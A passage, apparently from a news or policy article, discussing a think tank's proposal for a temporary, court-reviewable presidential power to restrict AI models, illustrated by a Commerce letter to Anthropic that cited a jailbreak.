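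The best arrangement would let the government issue an order quickly but make it expire early. Conner's think tank proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Under such a law, Commerce could still have sent its letter on the evening of 12 June. It would then have had perhaps a week to show a judge the jailbreak, explain why GPT-5.5 didn't need the same treatment, and let Anthropic answer.
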